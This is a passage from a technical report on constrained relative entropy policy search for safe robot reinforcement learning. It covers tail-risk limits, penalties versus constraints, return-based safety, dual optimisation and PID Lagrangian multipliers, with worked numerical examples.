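A mixture of policies can also violate a tail limit that each policy satisfies. Suppose one policy always has a cost of 5, and another has a cost of 10 in a quarter of its rollouts and 0 in the rest. The average cost over the worst half of rollouts is 5 for each policy. If the learner picks between them at random with equal probability, that average rises to 6.25, so a limit of 5 would allow either policy but not the mixture. This cannot happen with a limit on expected cost, because the expected cost of a mixture is the weighted average of the policies' expected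 costs. An upper-level policy is itself a mixture of controllers, so a limit on expected cost suits constrained REPS well.

Constrained REPS also would not gain much from a tail limit as long as each rollout counts only as safe or unsafe. If a share u of rollouts is unsafe and u is at most α, then unsafe rollouts make up a fraction u/α of the worst α of all rollouts. A CVaR limit d below 1 therefore requires u ≤ αd, which is just another limit on the unsafe share. A tail limit becomes useful when the learner also measures how bad an accident is. Pecka and colleagues put toppling over in the same category as touching an obstacle with a sensor, although one may do far more damage than the other.

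### Bad controllers and bad luck

Two upper-level policies can have the same expected safety but need different repairs. In what I will call the sorted policy, one controller in five always topples the robot and the rest never do. In the uniform policy, every controller topples the robot in one trial out of five, perhaps because the tracks slip at random. Both policies have an expected safety of 0.8.

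Running 100 controllers once each gives about 20 accidents under either policy. When each controller runs twice, the sorted policy gives about 20 controllers that fail both times and 80 that never fail, while the uniform policy gives about 4 that fail both times, 32 that fail once and 64 that never fail.

Discarding bad controllers fixes the sorted policy completely, with an information loss of log(1/0.8), or 0.223 nats. It doesn't help the uniform policy, because Σ p(ω) U(ω) is 0.2 for every choice of p. If the limit were δ = 0.1, no reweighting of these controllers could satisfy it. The engineer would have to find different controllers or change the conditions, such as by driving more slowly.

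A learner that runs each controller only once can treat the uniform policy as if it were the sorted one. It lowers the weight of the 20 controllers that failed, and the estimated unsafe share drops, perhaps to well below the limit. In the next batch, one trial in five fails again. This is the optimisation bias described earlier, now affecting the estimate of safety as well as reward.

A tail limit can distinguish the two policies if the learner applies it to the controllers' failure rates instead of to single rollouts. The worst fifth of controllers has an average failure rate of 1 under the sorted policy and 0.2 under the uniform one. Measuring those rates takes several rollouts per controller. Pecka and colleagues suggest a related check, which simulates the controller under several possible values of an important unknown, such as grip, and keeps the worst result. If slipping causes the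 accidents, this check could reject every controller in the uniform policy.

### A limit or a penalty

The alternative to a separate limit is to subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward. Adaptive Traversability, an earlier learning method for the same robot, did this. Its reward combined forward speed with penalties for steep body angles, excessive flipper motion and rough motion, plus a safety penalty that people assigned by hand, and each term needed a weight. Pecka and colleagues instead made safety a separate constraint.

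In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for constraints whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. A threshold has the same units as the quantity it limits, so "the robot may topple in at most 20% of rollouts" means the same on a pallet as on a staircase, and the check for toppling can be the same too. A penalty weight has no such meaning on its own, and the right value changes with the task and the scale of the reward.

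Finding the weight can also require repeated training. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicated, a neural network had to work with half of its parameters removed, and finding a penalty weight that achieved this took seven training runs. They also worry about accountability. Raising the permitted unsafe share from 0.2 to 0.3 visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning.

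The standard reply is that in a convex problem, a penalty with the right weight gives the same solution as the constraint. Ramirez and colleagues accept this and prove a version in which that weight is the Lagrange multiplier. The equivalence holds for a single update of constrained REPS, because expected reward and expected safety are linear in p and the KL bound is convex. When the KL bound is active, ordinary REPS with the reward R(ω) − λU(ω) and the right λ produces the same new distribution as the constrained update.

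However, the right weight can change from one update to the next. In the two-controller example from the first section, the fast controller gains an extra metre but topples in half of its trials. The best policy chooses the fast controller with probability 0.4, and the right weight is λ = 2.

Suppose the learner starts with a 0.1 probability of using the fast controller and takes small steps. The unsafe share is only 0.05, well under the limit of 0.2, so for now the penalty should be zero and the learner should move towards the fast controller. With the penalty fixed at 2, both controllers score 2 and the learner never moves. At 1.9, the fast controller scores 2.05 and repeated updates end with the robot always using it, while at 2.1 they end with the robot always using the cautious one. No fixed penalty takes the learner from 0.1 to 0.4 and keeps it there.

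In non-convex problems, there may be no penalty weight that gives the best permitted solution. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. If the limit is 0.5, the best permitted choice is x = π/6, where cos x is 0.87. A penalty turns the objective into cos x + w sin x, whose minimum is always at one end of the range, either at x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit, or at x = 0, where cos x is 1, which is higher than necessary. Training a neural network is usually non-convex, so a penalty can fail there in the same way.

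Choosing x at random makes this problem convex, but it can also put individual trials over the limit. Picking 0 and π/2 with equal probability gives an average sin x of 0.5 and an average cos x of 0.5, which is better than 0.87. A learner with a limit on the average would therefore choose this policy, even though half of its trials are at twice the limit.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about who sets the weight. The Lagrangian method that Ramirez and colleagues use as their illustration is also a penalty method, but it adjusts the weight during training. They do not object to fixed penalties for soft preferences. If reward and damage both have a price, subtracting damage from reward is natural. Otherwise, setting a limit requires someone to state how much harm is acceptable, though that number can be arbitrary too. Pecka and colleagues, for example, do not explain why they chose 0.8.

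### Safety as the ability to return

All of these limits concern harm that occurs during a rollout. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, instead define safety by whether the agent can still get back. A policy is safe if the agent, when recalled at a random time T, could return to its home state s₀ with high probability. Formally, there has to be a return policy π_r such that

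E[ P( reach s₀ from s_T using π_r ) ] ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is now the largest allowed probability of failing to return. The expectation averages over the recall time, the path taken so far and the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

The same return policy must work in every environment the agent considers possible. Otherwise, an agent could count as safe because it knows that a way back exists, without knowing which of two routes is the right one. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of safe states and actions is not enough, because safety can depend on how often the agent visits a state. For example, an action with a small chance of trapping the agent may be acceptable once, but an agent that repeats it forever is certain to be trapped eventually.

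Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out.

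Exploration was measured by how much it reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of the rover's terrain map. Without a safety constraint the reduction was only 3,214, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. With one, it was 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. A level of 1 was impossible. Every constrained rover therefore learned more than the unconstrained one, but among the constrained rovers the less cautious ones learned more.

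Pecka and colleagues consider this definition too strict because it excludes tasks in which actions can't be undone, or in which returning is impossible or pointless. For example, a rescue robot may have to drop off a ledge to reach someone, without needing to climb back up. Lowering the safety level slightly allows for a small chance of an accident that prevents return, but not for a planned drop from which the robot certainly can't return.

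One way to relax the definition is to replace the home state with a set of states. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) requires that the agent be able to reach a new state from a given set and return to that set along a safe path. This requirement would permit the drop if the ground below already belonged to the set, but not a drop into unknown territory.

A robot can break a sensor and still be able to drive home. It can also get stuck without any damage, as when a rover rolls gently into a crater it cannot leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore requires the robot both to avoid damage and to keep a way back. On Martian terrain, its method explored over 80% of the area that the rover could reach safely. A version that did not check for a way back soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target.

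Constrained REPS does not require that the robot be able to find its way back. This is reasonable for the pallet task because every rollout starts in front of the pallet again. A robot exploring a collapsed building alone would have no such reset, and a policy with an expected safety of 0.8 could still leave it stranded.

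## Reward, information loss and safety in one update

Pecka and colleagues put the bound on information loss and the limit on unsafe rollouts into the same optimisation problem. They added constraints to contextual REPS. Uchibe and Doya had done the same in 2007 with an older policy-gradient method, which required the user to choose the step size.

### The problem and its solution

Let S(ω) be 1 if the rollout of controller ω was safe and 0 if it was not. Leaving the context aside for now, the learner looks for the distribution p that solves:

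maximise Σ p(ω) R(ω)

subject to

KL(p‖q) ≤ ε

Σ p(ω) (1 − S(ω)) ≤ δ

Σ p(ω) = 1

Only the third line is new compared with REPS. It adds up the probabilities of the unsafe controllers and limits the total to δ.

The learner needs only a 0 or a 1 for each controller it has run, marking whether that controller was safe, and not a formula for which controllers are safe. A simulator can supply these labels. Pecka and colleagues call such constraints implicit and consider this an advantage over an earlier method that limited CVaR.

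The paper's notation for δ is inconsistent. The text describes δ as a "lower bound on safety" and gives it values such as 0.6, but in the inequality δ is the largest allowed share of unsafe rollouts. A value of 0.6 would therefore allow 60% of rollouts to be unsafe, whereas the intended meaning is that at least 60% must be safe. In this report's terms, that is a safety level of 0.6 and a δ of 0.4.

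The derivation follows the one for REPS, with one more multiplier. The safety multiplier λ adds the term λ(δ − Σ p(ω)(1 − S(ω))) to the Lagrangian. Setting the derivative with respect to p(ω) to zero gives

R(ω) − λ(1 − S(ω)) − η log( p(ω)/q(ω) ) − η − ν = 0

and therefore

p(ω) = q(ω) exp( ( R(ω) − λ(1 − S(ω)) )/η ) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new constraint is linear in p, so the problem remains convex and this solution is the maximum. If the ordinary REPS update already meets the safety level, λ is zero and the two updates are identical.

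The update reweights a safe controller by exp(R/η), as REPS does at the same temperature, and an unsafe one by exp(R/η) times exp(−λ/η). This extra factor is the same for every unsafe controller, so the relative weighting of two safe controllers, or of two unsafe ones, depends only on their rewards. The update does not remove unsafe controllers, and one with a high enough reward can gain probability.

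R − λ(1 − S) is an adjusted reward, in which λ is the penalty for an unsafe rollout. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) shows that many kinds of policy constraint correspond to changes in the reward, which an algorithm can learn during training. In this framework, a penalty for KL divergence adds −α log(π/π_T) to the reward, where π_T is the policy to stay near and α is the weight of the penalty. The derivative above contains the same kind of term, −η log(p/q).

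### More constraints, and the context

The same form covers other yes-or-no requirements. Pecka and colleagues also limit how often a controller commands a flipper angle that the joint cannot reach. This is rarely dangerous, because the motor drivers usually block the movement, but trying impossible controllers wastes learning time. Each requirement j has its own indicator C_j, limit δ_j and multiplier λ_j, and the adjusted reward becomes R − Σ λ_j(1 − C_j). All the requirements share one information-loss bound, so meeting one leaves less room for the others.

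If the pallet's height changes between trials, the problem also includes the condition on context features described earlier, which keeps the average features φ(s) at their observed values. The solution becomes

p(s, ω) ∝ q(s, ω) exp( ( R(s, ω) − θᵀφ(s) − λ(1 − S(s, ω)) )/η )

where θ holds one multiplier for each feature, and θᵀφ(s) is the baseline V(s) from contextual REPS.

This condition now protects the safety constraint as well. Without it, the learner could meet the required safety level by giving more weight to trials on low pallets instead of choosing safer actions. The protection depends on the features. If height is the only feature, the learner can still shift weight from low and high pallets to medium ones while keeping the average height fixed.

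The safety level is also an average over contexts. A policy that is always safe on low pallets and safe in 60% of trials on high ones meets a level of 0.8 if the two are equally common. In the pallet experiment, Pecka and colleagues kept the context at zero, so this did not affect their results.

### Four controllers

Suppose that the old policy draws each of four controllers with probability 0.25. Their rewards are 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the one with the highest reward is unsafe. The expected reward is 0.625 and the safe share is 0.75. With ε = 0.1, the update gives these probabilities:

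| Controller | Reward | Safe? | Old | New, without a safety constraint | New, with a safety level of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | No | 0.25 | 0.405 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.8 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.296 | 0.395 |
| C | 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.184 | 0.291 |
| D | 0.2 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.115 | 0.214 |
| Expected reward | | | 0.625 | 0.757 | 0.604 |
| Safe share | | | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

Without the safety constraint, the temperature is about 0.63. The expected reward rises by 0.13, mostly because the learner draws the unsafe controller more often.

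With the constraint, η is about 0.98 and λ about 1.54. Controller A's adjusted reward is 1.0 − 1.54 = −0.54, well below controller D's 0.2, so A ends with the lowest probability of the four. The update slightly lowers the expected reward because the old policy was below the required safety level and got much of its reward from the unsafe controller.

Expected reward falls faster as the required safety level rises. A level of 0.75, which only keeps the old safe share, allows an expected reward of 0.718. The reward drops to 0.604 at 0.90 and to 0.539 at 0.922, the highest level possible with 0.1 nats of information loss. Raising the safe share from 0.59 to 0.75 lowers the reward by 0.039, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.922 lowers the reward by 0.065.

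### What safety costs in nats

The limit of 0.922 does not depend on the rewards. It follows from the same chain rule for KL divergence that separated states from actions earlier. *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (2026) also states the rule for distributions split into groups. Let s₀ be the safe share under q and s the safe share under p. Splitting the controllers into safe and unsafe ones gives

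KL(p‖q) = s log(s/s₀) + (1 − s) log( (1 − s)/(1 − s₀) ) + s·KL_safe + (1 − s)·KL_unsafe

KL_safe measures how much the proportions among the safe controllers have changed, and KL_unsafe does the same for the unsafe ones. Neither can be negative, so moving the safe share from s₀ to s costs at least

s log(s/s₀) + (1 − s) log( (1 − s)/(1 − s₀) ) nats

To raise the probability of safety with the least relative entropy, the update scales the probabilities of all safe controllers up by one factor and those of all unsafe controllers down by another. This is Jeffrey's rule, which changes the probability of an event while preserving the relative probabilities of outcomes inside it and of those outside it. *Lüders' and quantum Jeffrey's rules as entropic projections* (2014) presents the rule as the update that minimises relative entropy given the new probabilities.

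In the four-controller example, raising the safe share from 0.75 to 0.90 uses 0.072 of the 0.1 nats. This change alone gives controller A a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.3, and lowers the expected reward from 0.625 to 0.55. Shifting probability from D towards B uses the remaining 0.028 nats and raises the expected reward to 0.604.

The cost grows roughly with the square of the improvement, and it can put a safety level out of reach. Suppose that only 20% of the old policy's rollouts are safe and the required level is 0.8. Getting there in one update costs 0.832 nats, more than eight times a bound of 0.1. If every update spends its whole bound on safety, the safe share rises as follows:

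| Update | Safe share before | Highest safe share with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.395 |
| 2 | 0.395 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.617 | 0.823 |

No distribution satisfies all the constraints in the first two updates. In the third, reaching the required safety level of 0.8 uses 0.078 of the 0.1 nats allowed, which leaves 0.022 for improving reward. Because the reference distribution moves with each update, three updates of at most 0.1 nats each can reach a safety level that a single update would need 0.832 nats to reach.

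With ε = 0.1 and a safety level of 0.8, no permitted update is safe enough if the old safe share is below 0.59. If the share is above 0.935, every permitted update is safe enough, so the safety constraint has no effect. Between these values, the learner has to balance reward against safety.

In practice, the learner must estimate the old safe share from its rollouts. If the true share is 0.59, an estimate from 150 rollouts has a standard error of 0.04, so the problem would be solvable for about half of all batches.

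The formula gives the smallest possible information loss, and it assumes that each controller is either safe or unsafe. When accidents depend on chance rather than on the controller, as under the uniform policy in the previous section, no ε is large enough to meet the safety constraint.

### The toy example of 2016

Pecka and colleagues illustrate their update with a policy with a single parameter, ω. They draw 1,000 samples from a Gaussian with mean 0.3 and variance 0.3. The reward is highest at ω = 0, but only values above 0.5 are safe, so the learner has to move away from the best reward. They set ε to 0.1 and the safety level to 0.6, and report that 0.6064 of the samples drawn from the new distribution were safe.

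These numbers do not quite fit together. The following check uses only the published settings and is not part of the paper. The standard deviation is √0.3, or 0.548, so the threshold lies 0.365 standard deviations above the mean and the Gaussian puts a probability of 0.357 on the safe side. Raising this to 0.6 costs at least

0.6 log( 0.6/0.357 ) + 0.4 log( 0.4/0.643 ) ≈ 0.12 nats

which is more than the allowed 0.1. With 0.1 nats, the safe share can reach only about 0.578. For the exact Gaussian, the problem therefore has no solution, whatever the shape of the reward.

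Chance could explain the difference, because the algorithm works with samples rather than the exact Gaussian, and the number of safe samples varies between batches. About 357 of the 1,000 samples are expected to be safe. A level of 0.6 becomes reachable if at least 379 are safe, which happens in roughly one batch in twelve. The reported 0.6064 would then be ordinary variation around 0.6 in the samples drawn afterwards.

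One of the settings could also be a misprint. Reading 0.3 as the standard deviation does not resolve the discrepancy, because the safe share would then start at 0.25 and the move would require an information loss of 0.27 nats. The discrepancy is small and does not affect the derivation, but it shows how easily someone can choose an incompatible information-loss bound and safety level, even in a one-parameter example.

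### When no permitted update is safe enough

Pecka and colleagues do not describe a separate rule for updates in which the constraints conflict. Later work on neural-network policies offers several, and most also apply to constrained REPS. They differ in which aim they compromise: staying near the data, meeting the safety level or raising the reward.

Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve almost the same problem for the actions in each state. They replace R and 1 − S with estimates of future reward and cost, and their solution has the same exponential form. Their proof assumes that some distribution strictly inside the KL bound meets the cost limit. If none does, λ grows without limit and the problem has no solution. They argue that this rarely happens in practice, because the user can choose a large KL bound.

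The algorithm can use a large bound because it has two stages. It first computes an ideal distribution under the large bound, then moves the actual policy towards that distribution under a much tighter bound. If the old policy was safe and the new one turns out not to be, the two are still so close that the next large bound includes the old policy, so at least one safe distribution is available. This argument requires a safe policy to return to, which a learner that starts with a safe share of 0.2 does not have.

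With a bound of 0.832 nats, that learner can reach the level of 0.8 in one update. But in a batch of 150 rollouts, only about 30 are safe, and these receive 80% of the weight, so each counts 16 times as much as an unsafe rollout with the same reward. The learner takes its largest step when it has the least evidence about safe behaviour. If no rollout in the batch is safe, even an unlimited bound does not help, because reweighting cannot create a safe sample. When the true safe share is 1%, 22% of batches of 150 contain no safe rollouts.

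When no step within the bound meets the limit, CPO, the method introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), temporarily ignores the reward and takes the step within the bound that lowers the cost the most. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) uses the same rule, but when every permitted step is safe, its method follows the reward alone. It solves the full constrained problem only when some permitted steps are safe and others are not.

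In constrained REPS, the corresponding update would multiply the weight of every unsafe controller by the same factor, chosen so that the update reaches the bound. This gives the shares of 0.395 and 0.617 in the table above.

Wagner and colleagues object that putting safety first can permanently limit the agent's reward. In their example, an agent can move from a starting state to a second state, where one action is dangerous and another is safe. The best policy is to move to the second state and take the safe action. At first, however, the agent sometimes takes the dangerous action, so going to the second state raises the expected cost. With a cost limit of zero, CPO's updates never make the agent more likely to go there. If it starts by going there 30% of the time, it can never earn more than 30% of the best possible reward.

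This trap arises only when the learner changes the action probabilities in each state separately. A learner that samples whole controllers scores "go there and act safely" separately from "go there and act dangerously". The first is a safe controller, so a safety-only update makes it more likely. Constrained REPS would therefore avoid this trap, provided that the policy it fits afterwards can distinguish the two controllers.

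**Relaxing the safety level.** Wagner and colleagues instead require each update to achieve a fixed fraction β of the largest possible reduction in cost, and use the room left within the bound to increase reward. Such an update always exists. The required reduction depends on the current policy, so this differs from choosing one looser limit for the whole run. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the ideal version of the update converges to the lowest possible cost for any β above 0, and to the highest reward available at that cost if β is also below 1.

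In the example where the safe share starts at 0.2, the first update can raise it by at most 0.195. With β = 0.7, the learner must raise it by 0.137, to 0.337. This uses only 0.051 nats, so giving up 30% of the possible improvement leaves almost half of the bound for increasing reward.

*CSPO* (2026) calculates the smallest change in the policy's parameters that would bring the cost back to its limit, but warns that aiming for the limit in one update can be too aggressive when the gradient estimates are noisy. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) tries to protect the reward while bringing the cost back to its limit. Its method reduces cost within the region where the reward does not fall, and accepts a loss of reward only if no policy in that region meets the limit.

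The next table compares the three responses for a learner that starts with a safe share of 0.2, must reach 0.8 and runs 150 rollouts before each update. It assumes that the estimates are exact and that the learner can represent every distribution it computes. The last column gives the expected number of unsafe rollouts before the policy first reaches 0.8.

| Response | Safe share after one update | Nats spent on safety in that update | Nats left for reward | Updates needed | Unsafe rollouts |
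|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge ε to 0.832 | 0.80 | 0.832 | 0 | 1 | 120 |
| Keep ε = 0.1, safety alone | 0.395 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 268 |
| Keep ε = 0.1, require 70% of the possible improvement | 0.337 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 4 | 350 |

Enlarging the bound appears to cause the fewest accidents, but it also depends most on the estimates being exact. If unsafe rollouts happen only in a simulator, as in most of the pallet experiment, they waste little more than computing time, and relaxing the safety level is reasonable. The case for putting safety first is stronger on a robot that runs every controller it samples.

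None of these responses keeps every policy within the limit, because the starting policy is already outside it. If the starting policy meets the safety level, the problem always has a solution, since leaving the policy unchanged has an information loss of zero and satisfies every constraint. Even then, approximation errors can produce a policy that breaks the constraint although the update was meant to satisfy it, which is why *Constrained Policy Optimization* includes its recovery step.

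## Finding the weights by dual optimisation

The formula for the new distribution has two unknowns, the temperature η and the safety multiplier λ. Any positive η and any λ of zero or more give valid probabilities, but most pairs produce a distribution that either breaks a limit or earns less reward than the limits allow. Pecka and colleagues find the right pair by optimising the dual function, which depends only on η and λ.

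### From the Lagrangian to the dual

For probabilities that sum to 1, the Lagrangian of constrained REPS is

L = Σ p(ω) [ R(ω) − λ(1 − S(ω)) − η log( p(ω)/q(ω) ) ] + ηε + λδ

The closed-form solution from the previous section gives

log( p(ω)/q(ω) ) = ( R(ω) − λ(1 − S(ω)) )/η − log Z

Substituting this into the square brackets cancels the reward and the penalty and leaves η log Z for every ω. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the dual function is

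g(η, λ) = η log Σ q(ω) exp( ( R(ω) − λ(1 − S(ω)) )/η ) + ηε + λδ

The learner has to minimise g, which is the highest value the Lagrangian can reach for given multipliers. If a distribution satisfies both limits, its Lagrangian is at least as large as its expected reward, because any unused part of a limit adds to the Lagrangian. So g is never lower than the highest expected reward possible within the limits, and minimising g gives the tightest such bound.

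The learner does not know R and S for every possible controller, only for the N it has run. Because it drew them from q, a plain average over the samples replaces the sum weighted by q:

g(η, λ) ≈ η log( (1/N) Σ exp( ( Rᵢ − λ(1 − Sᵢ) )/η ) ) + ηε + λδ

If the context varies, we subtract θᵀφ(sᵢ) from each reward and add θᵀφ̂ to the terms at the end, where φ̂ is the average feature vector in the data. Each further yes-or-no requirement adds its own penalty and a λⱼδⱼ term.

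### Each gradient is the slack in one constraint

Differentiating g gives two quantities that are easy to interpret:

∂g/∂η = ε − KL(p‖q)

∂g/∂λ = δ − Σ p(ω)(1 − S(ω))

Here p is the distribution that the current multipliers produce. The derivative for η is the limit on information loss minus the loss under p, and the derivative for λ is the limit on the unsafe share minus the share under p. If p moves too far from q, the derivative for η is negative, so a minimiser raises η, which moves p back towards q. If the unsafe share is too large, the derivative for λ is negative and the minimiser raises λ. At the minimum, each constraint either has no slack or has a multiplier of zero. The derivative for θ is likewise the difference between the observed average features and those under p.

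In the four-controller example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a first guess of η = 1 and λ = 1 gives g = 0.621. The resulting distribution has an information loss of 0.046 nats and an unsafe share of 0.164. The slacks are +0.054 and −0.064, so η should fall and λ should rise. The minimum is at η ≈ 0.98 and λ ≈ 1.54, where

g ≈ 0.352 + 0.098 + 0.154 = 0.604

This is the expected reward of the constrained update, so the bound is exact here.

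### Why it is a minimum, and why the problem is small

The 2016 paper states the dual problem with "max", but its algorithm correctly takes the argmin. When the batch contains a safe sample, g has no maximum. If λ grows while η stays fixed, the weights of the unsafe samples vanish and the first term of g levels off, but λδ keeps growing. The paper also requires λ to be strictly positive, which rules out updates where the correct value of λ is zero.

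For any fixed distribution p, the Lagrangian is an affine function of the multipliers, and the dual g is the maximum of these functions over all p. A maximum of affine functions is always convex, so any local minimum of g is a global minimum.

Peters and colleagues argue for convexity differently, by rewriting the REPS dual in terms of 1/η, but their argument does not hold in general. For example, if two controllers are equally likely but have different rewards, and ε is below 0.693, the rewritten function is concave when 1/η is large. Their conclusion still holds, because a change of variable moves the minimum without creating new ones.

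Without the dual, the learner would have to choose a probability for every sample, which means 150 probabilities in a typical update on the pallet task and 1,000 in the one-parameter toy example. The dual has one variable per constraint, because the multipliers determine every weight through the same formula. More samples lengthen the sum in g but do not add variables.

When safety is a single yes-or-no label, one variable is enough. Let A be the sum of exp(Rᵢ/η) over the safe samples and B the same sum over the unsafe ones. For a given η, the λ that brings the unsafe share to exactly δ is

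λ = η log( (1 − δ)B / (δA) )

or zero if this is negative. Only η then remains to search for.

### Multipliers as prices

At the minimum, η is the rate at which expected reward grows with the information-loss bound, and λ is the rate at which it grows with the permitted unsafe share. In the four-controller example, η = 0.98, so raising the bound ε from 0.10 to 0.11 nats should add 0.0098 to the expected reward. Solving the problem again gives a gain of 0.0090. Lowering the required safety level from 0.90 to 0.89 should add 0.0154, and actually adds 0.0140. Both predictions are slightly too high because each further relaxation adds less reward than the one before.

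The multipliers apply only to small changes in the constraints. Lowering the safety level from 0.90 to 0.75 adds 0.114, about half the 0.23 estimated from λ = 1.54. The table gives the multipliers at other safety levels, with ε fixed at 0.1.

| Required safety level | η | λ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0 | 0.757 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.718 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.54 | 0.604 |
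| 0.92 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 0.559 |
| 0.93 | no solution | no solution | no solution |

An engineer can use these multipliers to see which limit reduces expected reward more. At a level of 0.92, meeting the safety constraint uses nearly all of the permitted information loss, so both multipliers are large, and a slightly larger ε would help more than any change to the rewards.

### Slater's condition and runaway multipliers

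The Lagrange multipliers stay finite if Slater's condition holds. For constrained REPS, this means that some distribution has an information loss strictly below ε and an unsafe share strictly below δ.

How far a permitted policy can get below the cost limit also restricts how large λ can be. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove a bound for CMDPs that carries over directly. If a permitted policy's cost is below the limit by a margin ξ, then λ is at most the best constrained reward minus that policy's reward, divided by ξ. In the four-controller example, the safest distribution within 0.1 nats has a safe share of 0.922 and a reward of 0.539, so λ can be at most about 2.9. The bound becomes useless as ξ approaches zero.

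If no distribution meets both limits, g has no minimum. To see why, let η and λ grow together with λ = cη. The rewards then hardly affect the weights, and apart from a term that stays bounded, g equals

η [ log( s₀ + (1 − s₀)e^(−c) ) + ε + cδ ]

where s₀ is the old safe share. With the best choice of c, the bracket equals ε minus the smallest information loss that can reach the safety level. If ε is too small, the bracket is negative and g falls forever. For a learner that starts at a safe share of 0.2, must reach 0.8 and has ε = 0.1, the bracket is 0.1 − 0.832 = −0.732. Every extra unit of η, with λ rising by 2.77, lowers g by 0.732.

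In practice, a solver stops at an iteration limit or a cap on the multipliers, and the cap determines which constraint is violated. With a high cap on λ alone, the solution stays within the information-loss bound and uses almost all of the allowed loss to increase safety, raising the safe share to about 0.395. With a cap on η alone, the solution reaches the safety level of 0.8 but exceeds the information-loss bound. The weights look ordinary in both cases, so the program should check both slacks before using them. A batch with no safe rollouts is worse, because λ then grows without changing the weights.

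### Solving it on a computer

Peters and colleagues minimise their dual with BFGS, a standard method that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients. Pecka and colleagues found an interior-point solver fastest. It keeps its trial values strictly inside the allowed region, which suits this problem because η must stay positive and λ must not go below zero. Plain BFGS does not enforce these bounds, and a common way to keep η positive is to optimise log η instead.

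The exponentials need care. A reward of 3 metres and a trial value of η = 0.004 call for exp(750), which is too large for ordinary double-precision arithmetic. Writing fᵢ for the adjusted reward Rᵢ − λ(1 − Sᵢ) and subtracting the largest of them first avoids the problem:

η log( (1/N) Σ exp(fᵢ/η) ) = f_max + η log( (1/N) Σ exp( (fᵢ − f_max)/η ) )

The largest exponential is now exp(0) = 1, and any that underflow to zero belong to samples whose weight is negligible anyway.

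A very small η can also be the true solution. Suppose trials score 1 or 0 and 59% succeed. Putting all the weight on the successes gives a relative entropy of log(1/0.59), or 0.53 nats. This is below a bound of ε = 0.8, so the bound never takes effect and the minimum lies at η = 0, where the formula divides by zero. A small positive floor on η keeps the calculation stable. An η at the floor indicates that ε is too large to restrain the update, which may be a reason to lower ε.

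None of this removes sampling error, since the solver treats the batch averages as exact.

### One running multiplier instead of a full solution

Constrained REPS can solve its dual completely at every update because the best weights for any η and λ come from a formula. A neural-network policy usually has no such formula. Evaluating its dual at a single value of λ would mean training the network to convergence with that penalty. (The method of Liu and colleagues avoids this by keeping a dual of the REPS kind for its intermediate distribution.)

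The usual shortcut keeps one multiplier throughout training and adjusts it a little after each policy update:

λ ← max( 0, λ + K_I (C − d) )

Each update to λ is one gradient step of size K_I on the dual, whose slope is d − C, where C is the latest measured cost and d is the cost limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy will violate the constraint if λ reacts too slowly.

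Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain why the rule is inherently slow to react. The multiplier λ is a running sum of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaked. The penalty is then too high and pushes the cost well below the limit. λ now falls, and it reaches its lowest point just as the cost climbs back to the limit, so the cost overshoots again.

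The two-controller example reproduces this exactly. The fast controller has probability p, the expected distance is 2 + p metres, the unsafe share is 0.5p and its limit is 0.2. If p and λ both follow their gradients in small steps,

dp/dt = 1 − 0.5λ  and  dλ/dt = K_I (0.5p − 0.2)

Together these equations describe a weight on a frictionless spring, with its resting point at p = 0.4 and λ = 2. Suppose training starts at p = 0.1, with λ already at its correct value of 2. The unsafe share is below the limit, so λ falls and p rises. After that, p keeps swinging between 0.1 and 0.7, and the unsafe share between 0.05 and 0.35, without settling. Stooke and colleagues, citing a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, explain that the friction generally comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. This example has no friction because both are straight lines.

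From the same starting point, with ε = 0.02 and exact estimates, constrained REPS instead raises p to 0.16, 0.24, 0.33 and then 0.40, where it stays. The multiplier λ is zero for the first three updates and 2 at the fourth. Each update computes λ from the current batch, so accumulated violations from earlier batches cannot make it overshoot.

### What PID control changes

Stooke and colleagues keep the running multiplier but add two terms to it. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, and the rule is

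λ = max( 0, K_P (C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, C − C_prev) )

Here I is the running sum of C − d, never allowed below zero, and C_prev is the previous cost. The proportional term reacts immediately to the current violation and relaxes as soon as the cost falls. In the spring analogy, it supplies the missing friction. With K_P = 4√K_I, the two-controller learner overshoots once, to an unsafe share of 0.22 instead of 0.35, and then settles at 0.20. The derivative term reacts to a rising cost even before the cost reaches the limit, but does not resist a falling one. The integral term is still needed to hold λ at its positive value at rest, when the other two terms are zero.

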